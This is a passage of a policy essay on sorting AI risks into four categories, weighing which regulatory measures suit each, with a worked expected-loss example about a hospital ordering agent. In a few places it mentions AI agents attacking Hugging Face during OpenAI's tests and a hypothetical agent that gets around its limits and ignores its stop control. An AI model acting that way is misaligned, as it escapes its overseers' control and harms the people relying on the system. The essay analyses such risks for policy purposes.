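Overlapping categories are a bigger problem for a ranking than for a simple list, because the order also depends on how the risks are divided. Disinformation and the loss of a shared reality are closely related. If they had been one item, between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts would have chosen it, depending on how many chose both, and any share above 26.8% would have put it first. Saeri and colleagues also concede that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, two of the top three by severity.

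The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These percentages are best read as a measure of concern. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which are very different events. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than most. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than good forecasters do.

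Another result is evidence against using only four categories. Even assuming that organisations and governments made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks, the experts still gave five of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Three of the five were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues argue that several of these risks persist largely for economic reasons, such as large companies' advantage in buying computing power.

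The study also shows how a gap in one classification can affect another. The 24 risks included harm to AI systems themselves, in case such systems can suffer. But none of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale applied to an AI system, so the experts did not know how to rate this risk. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their charts and warned readers not to conclude from the low scores that the risk is unimportant.

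### The human rights criticism

Besides objecting to missing items, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that technical categories make risk look like an objective property of a model, when it depends on human choices about what to name, measure and address. If risk is seen as a property of the model, managing it becomes a job for the companies and their engineers, and questions about people's rights, who should answer for a harm and how to put it right receive less attention.

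One of their examples is Anthropic's release of the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Citing national security, the US government used export controls to make the company suspend access, and later lifted the restrictions. Public discussion focused on what the models could do and how to grade the severity of attempts to bypass their safeguards. Domino and Weedon note that the government had given no clear process or standard of evidence. Their other example is the attack on Hugging Face, where headlines about rogue AI drew attention away from the people who designed the test.

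They also point out that institutions build classifications for their own purposes. In the Chinese framework, for example, TC260 lists among the weaknesses "inherent" to AI the danger that certain countries will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. That is a decision by a foreign government, and it is hard to see how it is inherent in the technology. An American list would be unlikely to classify it that way.

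A risk on the framework's list has a better chance of being covered by a technical standard than one that isn't. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may follow it. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards only four months after the framework's first version.

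The criticism applies only in part to the four categories, because compliance failure covers the many rights that the law protects by placing duties on others. For example, the older applicants whom iTutorGroup's software rejected had a right not to suffer discrimination, and the category covers the accusation that the company violated it. But it does not cover strong moral claims that no law yet protects.

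The harder problem is that none of the four sorting questions mentions the person harmed. In the exam board example, the software gave good essays low marks at random, though the board broke no rule. This counts as a system failure, and a developer can then repair the software for next year's students. But this year's students have still lost their university places, and nothing in the classification prompts anyone to re-mark their essays.

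Domino and Weedon overstate how much accountability is being overlooked. Within months of the attack on Hugging Face, several American states had included AI break-ins in their lawsuits against OpenAI, and the European Commission had demanded documents from two developers. Their argument about remedy is stronger. An assessor could partly address it by asking a fifth question: who was harmed, and what would put it right for them? This would not require a new category, and it would apply to the translators as well as the students.

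### Judging a scheme by its purpose

A hospital sorts the same patient by urgency on arrival, by illness on the ward and by treatment on the bill, and all three classifications can be valid. Bengio and colleagues similarly defend their three groups as a structured way to analyse different mechanisms of harm. On this view, a classification can be useful even if it doesn't cover every risk and its categories overlap.

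Whether it matters more that the categories are complete or that they are separate depends on their use. Someone compiling statistics needs separate categories, or at least a rule against counting an incident twice. If officials find that OpenAI and Anthropic breached their duties, the four incidents of 2025 and 2026 will produce six entries, four as system failures and two as compliance failures. For a company checking a product before release, completeness matters more. Slattery and colleagues suggest using their 24 types of risk as a checklist for this, and overlap between items does little harm there.

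The overlap is useful when investigating a single incident, because an investigator needs different evidence for each category. She needs the agent's logs to establish a system failure, and the contract and the law to establish a compliance failure. If she could choose only one category, she might stop looking after finding the first fault.

Appealing to a scheme's purpose can excuse any gap after the fact. The defence is fair only if people say beforehand what the scheme is for and then keep to that use. The four categories are well suited to working out what happened in an incident involving a particular system. But a minister who used them as a list of everything to worry about would have no reason to ask about power centralisation, which the experts placed in the top five on both of their lists.

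## Does separating the categories help policymakers choose what to do?

A minister usually has to choose a measure for a particular problem, within her budget and legal powers. Separating the categories should help her if measures work by addressing causes, because a careless hospital, a faulty program, a thief and an agent that ignores its stop control are different causes. It helps less with measures that reduce several risks at once, and least in an emergency, when officials may have to act before anyone knows what has gone wrong.

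### Matching measures to causes

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), traces two of the categories to different choices by developers. He writes that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what it is doing inside, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. A company could therefore do well at preventing misuse and badly at keeping control of its model. For example, a model that refuses every question about nerve agents might still not stop when told to.

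The table extends this reasoning to all four categories, using the hospital and its ordering agent.

| Category | Measures that fit | What they act on | A case they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance failure | Audits and penalties | An organisation's reasons to follow rules | The agent misreads a unit at a hospital that followed every rule |
| System failure | Reliability testing and recalls | Faults in the product | An employee uses a sound agent to order opioids for invented patients |
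| Malicious use | Customer identity checks and access limits | Who can use the system, and for what | An honest pharmacist receives a faulty dosage |
| Loss of control | Shutdown capacity and emergency plans | People's ability to stop the system | The hospital skips a compulsory test and nothing goes wrong |

An auditor would find nothing to penalise in the first case, and the agent would misread the next prescription in the same way. A recall would stop the opioid thefts, but it would also take a working product away from every other hospital, and the employee could go back to forging paper orders. An identity check would confirm the pharmacist's identity but wouldn't catch the wrong dose. Even if staff at the last hospital rehearsed a shutdown every month, the test would still be missing.

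A measure that works can still waste money if it targets a category that causes few of the incidents. Suppose ordering agents cause 1,000 harmful incidents a year, of which 900 are faults and 100 are crimes, and a regulator can afford one programme. Identity checks would prevent 80% of the crimes, while better testing would prevent 30% of the faults. A regulator who compared only these percentages would choose identity checks and prevent 80 incidents, but one who also counted the incidents in each category would choose testing and prevent 270.

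The ability to shut down an AI system is a partial exception to the idea that each measure addresses a particular cause of harm. It guards against loss of control, but it also helps when a system has an ordinary bug or when a thief is using it and their account can't be closed.

### Measures that serve several categories

Incident reporting is useful because people can do it before they have classified anything. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a set of policy proposals from December, calls for mandatory reporting of defined critical incidents, with separate, protected channels for sharing near misses and warning signs. If a hospital had to report faults to a medicines regulator, crimes to the police and escaped agents to a third body, it would need to know the category before it could report. It would probably hold back the strangest cases, the ones officials most need to hear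 about. A single form could include the four sorting questions and allow "don't know" as an answer.

Outside testing also serves more than one purpose. Amodei wants the law to require every leading AI company to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. According to passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), these evaluators would judge whether the company's safety practices are adequate and verify that they "operate as described". Judging adequacy could cover system failure, malicious use and loss of control, while verifying that a company does what it says is closer to a compliance audit.

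Security protects against both people and models. Securing a model's weights stops a thief from copying them and makes it harder for the model to send a copy of itself elsewhere. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Limiting permissions also protects against more than one kind of risk. Microsoft proposes giving every agent its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task needs. Those limits would restrain the hospital's agent whether it had a bug, had been tricked by a thief or was trying to open an account of its own.

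These examples are a good reason not to give each category its own ministry, but a weaker reason to abandon the categories, because even a shared measure such as testing has to address each kind of risk. Testers looking for faulty dosages need thousands of ordinary prescriptions. To test for malicious use, they have to act like thieves, and to test for loss of control, they have to order a shutdown in the middle of a task. An evaluator who ran only the first kind of test could truthfully report that the agent had passed, and a minister might take that as reassurance about all three risks.

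### What 2,206 proposed measures reveal about coverage

One way to look for neglected risks is to count the measures proposed against each one. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* is a database of 2,206 such measures from 47 documents. Its researchers screened more than 12,000 records and asked 104 experts for suggestions, which produced another 90 documents to consider. The 47 documents they kept date from 2018 to 2026, and about half are from 2025.

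The researchers gave each measure six labels: what it aims to achieve, how it brings about change, who carries it out, when in a system's life it applies, which risk it addresses and which stage of risk management it supports. They used a language model for much of this labelling and checked its output against human reviewers' judgments. A minister who searches by risk alone will find many measures that only a developer can carry out, so she also needs the label for who acts.

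The database records which measures people have proposed, but not which ones organisations use or how well they work. A category with 500 proposals might be well protected, or it might only have received more attention from people who write frameworks. The 500 might also be variations on a few ideas.

Apparent gaps are also hard to interpret because the researchers excluded documents that dealt with a single sector, a single type of AI system or a single risk. They would have left out a hospital standard for testing prescription software, for example, or a manual for recovering from a loss of control. Those would be among the most specific measures for two of the four categories, so a low count for either category would be weak evidence that nobody had worked on it.

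The database shows that policymakers have plenty of ideas to choose from. There is much less evidence about which ones work, as was the case with IST's 39 strategies against compliance failure.

### Acting before anyone knows the category

In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran a crisis exercise about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. The organisers gradually added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had achieved artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). The players might have been facing an escaped system, a hostile state or both. A laboratory can try to shut down an escaped system, but shutting down an American laboratory does little to stop a foreign government's attack.

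One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events, and he doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive enough plan. This is one person's impression of a scenario designed to be confusing. Still, it points to a weakness in having a separate plan for each category, since officials could not use any of the plans until they knew which one applied. A plan for the first few hours could apply whatever the category, and would list who is in charge, who can disconnect what, and whom to call.

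The same difficulty arose less dramatically in November 2026, during a series of failures listed in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Microsoft's email and workplace tools went down around the world on 11 November. Two days later, a malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. Payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase ran late on 16 November. The next day, Apple, the hotel company Marriott and an internal network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information all had problems.

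The explanations for the outages were mostly mundane and had little to do with one another, despite the conspiracy theories on social media. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update. Microsoft eventually traced part of its trouble to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer, and said that AI agents were not the cause. The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. The same Associated Press story also reports one attack, on an unclassified CIA system, which an anonymous source confirmed. An official who assumed that all of that month's incidents were of one kind would have either mistaken most of them for attacks or missed the breach.

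On this evidence, none of the outages was a failure of an AI system, though AI may have played an indirect part in the NSA's. The agency said its network had gone offline during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, added that AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and that after organisations rushed to patch them, some systems did "not come back up". If Clayton is right, a measure against malicious use caused a malfunction, and an office responsible only for malicious use would have recorded the patch as a success.

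Officials can't ignore the categories when time is short, because the law often depends on them. The police need to suspect a crime, a product regulator needs a faulty product, and the armed forces need something closer to an attack. *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say* (Geller, 2026) describes an IST survey of 111 national security practitioners, who named speed and legal frameworks as the biggest obstacles to dealing with AI threats. The two obstacles make each other worse, because an official may have no legal power to act until somebody has classified the incident, and a fast-moving incident leaves little time to do that.

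### A worked decision under uncertainty

A hypothetical case shows how much knowing the category helps a policymaker decide what to do. A hundred hospitals use the same ordering agent, and one night opioid orders triple at forty of them. The cause might be a fault, a gang with stolen passwords, or an agent that has got around its limits and no longer responds to the hospitals' controls. The national health agency can patch the software, block the suspicious users, or shut the whole service down at the data centre with a switch the agent cannot reach. The table gives the loss in millions of dollars for each combination of cause and response.

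| Action | If it is a system failure | If it is malicious use | If it is a loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the software | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Block the users | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Shut down the service | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Patching the hospitals' ordering service repairs a fault with little disruption, but a gang that has logged in keeps its access. Blocking users removes that access without fixing the fault, and neither measure stops an AI agent that is beyond the hospitals' control. Shutting the service down causes the same disruption whatever the problem is, because every hospital has to order by hand until the service returns.

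Suppose the agency's experts put the chances at 50% for a system failure, 30% for malicious use and 20% for a loss of control. To find the expected loss from an action, the agency multiplies each loss by its probability and adds the results. For patching, that is:

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 23.5

Blocking users has an expected loss of 25.3, compared with 6 for shutting the service down. The agency should therefore shut it down, even though the experts think a fault is the most likely cause.

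Now suppose the chances are 60%, 39% and 1%. Patching is best, with an expected loss of 5.5, compared with 6 for shutting down and 7.39 for blocking users.

If the agency knew the category before acting, it would patch a fault, block a gang or shut down an out-of-control agent. With the first set of chances, its expected loss would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.

| | Chances of 50%, 30% and 20% | Chances of 60%, 39% and 1% |
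|---|---|---|
| Best action without knowing the category | Shut down: 6 | Patch: 5.5 |
| Expected loss if the agency knows the category first | 2 | 1.05 |
| Saving from knowing | 4 | 4.45 |

The agency should give up no more than the saving to get a perfect diagnosis, counting any harm that occurs while it waits. If the damage grows by $1 million an hour, a five-hour investigation allows another $5 million of damage and is not worth waiting for in either case.

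Knowing the category is worth slightly more when a loss of control is almost ruled out. In the first case, where a loss of control is more likely, shutting down protects the hospitals from the $100 million loss, and a diagnosis would only save them an unnecessary shutdown. In the second, most of the saving comes from avoiding the mistake of patching software while a gang is still robbing the hospitals. So distinguishing a fault from a crime can be worth a lot even when neither is a catastrophe.

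The best action also depends heavily on the small chance of a loss of control. If the relative odds of a fault and a crime stay the same as in the second case, patching stops being the best action once that chance passes about 1.5%, and few experts responding to an incident in the middle of the night could tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance.

The weakest assumption is that the shutdown always works, even against an agent that has already got around the hospitals' controls. If the data-centre switch worked only half the time against such an agent, and the loss was 100 when it failed, the expected loss from shutting down would rise from 6 to 15.4 in the first case, still well below 23.5. Another simplification is that the agency can act only once. A real agency could shut the service down for two hours, investigate, and restart it with a patch.

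A deeper objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) points out that there is little historical evidence for many AI risks and that models are changing quickly. Their guide, developed with support from the Montreal AI institute Mila, advises governments to reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm spreads and keep the capacity to adapt.

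In the hospitals' case, that would mean changing the losses in the table instead of refining the chances. If each hospital kept enough staff who could order by hand, the loss from a shutdown might fall from 6 to 3. Shutting down would then be the best action with either set of chances, and knowing the category first would save only 1.6 or 1.98. Preparing for a shutdown can therefore partly replace identifying the category, although the hospitals would have to pay those staff even on nights when nothing happened.

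Compliance failure has no column in the table because it can accompany any of the other three. Suppose the developer had promised the hospitals an identity check and never built it. That would add a compliance failure to the theft, but the agency's best response that night would still be to block the gang. The broken promise would matter later, when a court had to decide whether the developer, as well as the thieves, was liable for the losses. The agency should therefore save the logs before it patches anything, since a patch may overwrite the evidence.

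### Current US proposals, category by category

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for stricter rules on a single day at the start of December 2026. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to Amodei's plan and prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do. The table sorts some of the main measures, along with the government's June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models.

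| Measure | Who proposed or ordered it | Category it fits best | What it does little about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on customers who want high-risk abilities or very large amounts of computing power | Microsoft | Malicious use | Faults that affect honest customers |
| A "safety brake" outside the model | Microsoft | Loss of control | Incidents that nobody has noticed |
| A wait before a new model may help to build the next | Amodei | Loss of control | Crimes committed with models already on sale |
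| Embedded evaluators | Amodei | All four | Deployers too small to have any |
| Product liability without an approval system | Sacks | System failure | Harm too large for a company to pay for |
| Withdrawal of two models | US government | Malicious use | Copies that the developer runs itself |

Microsoft discusses malicious use and human control in the same chapter but proposes different remedies for them, much as the case for separation would suggest. To prevent misuse, companies would check who is getting access, who ultimately controls it and whether later activity looks suspicious. To preserve control, high-consequence systems would have a tested brake that can pause, isolate or terminate them. Microsoft gives system failure less attention. It wants governments to set standards for safety and robustness, but mainly as part of testing the most advanced models. That testing would probably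 not cover a hospital's ordering agent built on last year's model, which can still misread a unit.

Microsoft also refers to "loss-of-control incidents" in the past six months. If that includes the attack on Hugging Face, the label could lead a legislator to choose the wrong remedy. A brake would not have helped until OpenAI noticed the attack, but better monitoring might have ended it on the first day. Microsoft's proposals are better than its label because they also include monitoring.

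Most of Amodei's plan applies to more than one category. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. The government could block a model's training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The waiting period belongs most clearly to one category. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models. That would give testers some time to discover misalignment before the model helped develop its successor.

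Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. He generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland expects this would gain about two weeks if the company kept to it. He supports much of the plan but thinks it is far too weak. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and then a deal with China to slow down, because he thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

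Amodei and Lifland are arguing about loss of control. A two-month delay is a long time for a company repairing a filter against fraud, but it may be trivial if the danger is permanent and the remedy would take decades of research. Someone who worried only about malicious use or ordinary faults could accept Amodei's plan and see no need for Lifland's.

Sacks made a different complaint, calling the November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises the Axios column. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. In October he had made a more specific criticism of an earlier bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according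 to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

He has a point about fixed thresholds. If the cost of computing halved every year, a training run that costs $50 million today would cost about $1.6 million in five years, and many start-ups could afford one. A threshold based on computing power also makes sense for malicious use and loss of control, where the danger grows with a model's abilities, but makes little sense for system failure, because a small model can get a dose wrong too.

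Sacks's alternative also suits some categories better than others. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies. Liability works well for a faulty dosage, because there is an injured patient, a product to examine and a company that can pay. The prospect of paying also gives the company a reason to test. Liability is less effective against malicious use, where a court must divide the blame between the developer and a criminal who may have no money. It is weakest for a severe loss of control, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns and there might be no survivors to claim compensation.

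In the passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws. This counts against the charge of regulatory capture, since a company that wanted to write its own rules would usually ask for protection from lawsuits and state laws. But it doesn't refute the charge, because large companies can bear the fixed costs of audits and evaluators more easily than small ones, whatever their motives for proposing these measures.

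Respondents to IST's survey had a related worry, that the government's dependence on industry expertise leaves it open to capture. This is a problem for nearly every measure in the table. Microsoft says governments should build on testing practices emerging in the industry while keeping authority over the requirements. A government with no testers of its own would struggle to use that authority.

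### What the June 2026 order left unclear

The order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export controls. Export controls limit who may have a technology, so they suit the risk of malicious use.

The order was broad for that purpose, because it took the models away from honest customers as well as dangerous ones, as a recall would. That can still be the right choice when officials cannot tell which customers are dangerous, just as shutting down was the health agency's best action in the first version of the worked decision. For a loss of control, however, withdrawing a model from customers may be too narrow. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests, and customer access played no part in the attack.

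Domino and Weedon criticised how the government reached its decision. Amodei wants the government to follow a well-defined process when using any power to block a model, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland agrees that the government should have the power, but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of assessing risk is so immature.

Naming the category would give an order a condition for ending, though those judgements would still not be easy. If the government feared malicious use, it could restore access once the developer had repaired the safeguards and outside testers had failed to get past them. After a system failure, the developer would have to show that it had found the fault and that the repaired system passed the test it had previously failed. If officials suspected a loss of control, the developer would have to successfully shut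 down every copy it was running in front of independent witnesses. An emergency order could leave the category open for the first few days and require officials to name it before they extend the order.
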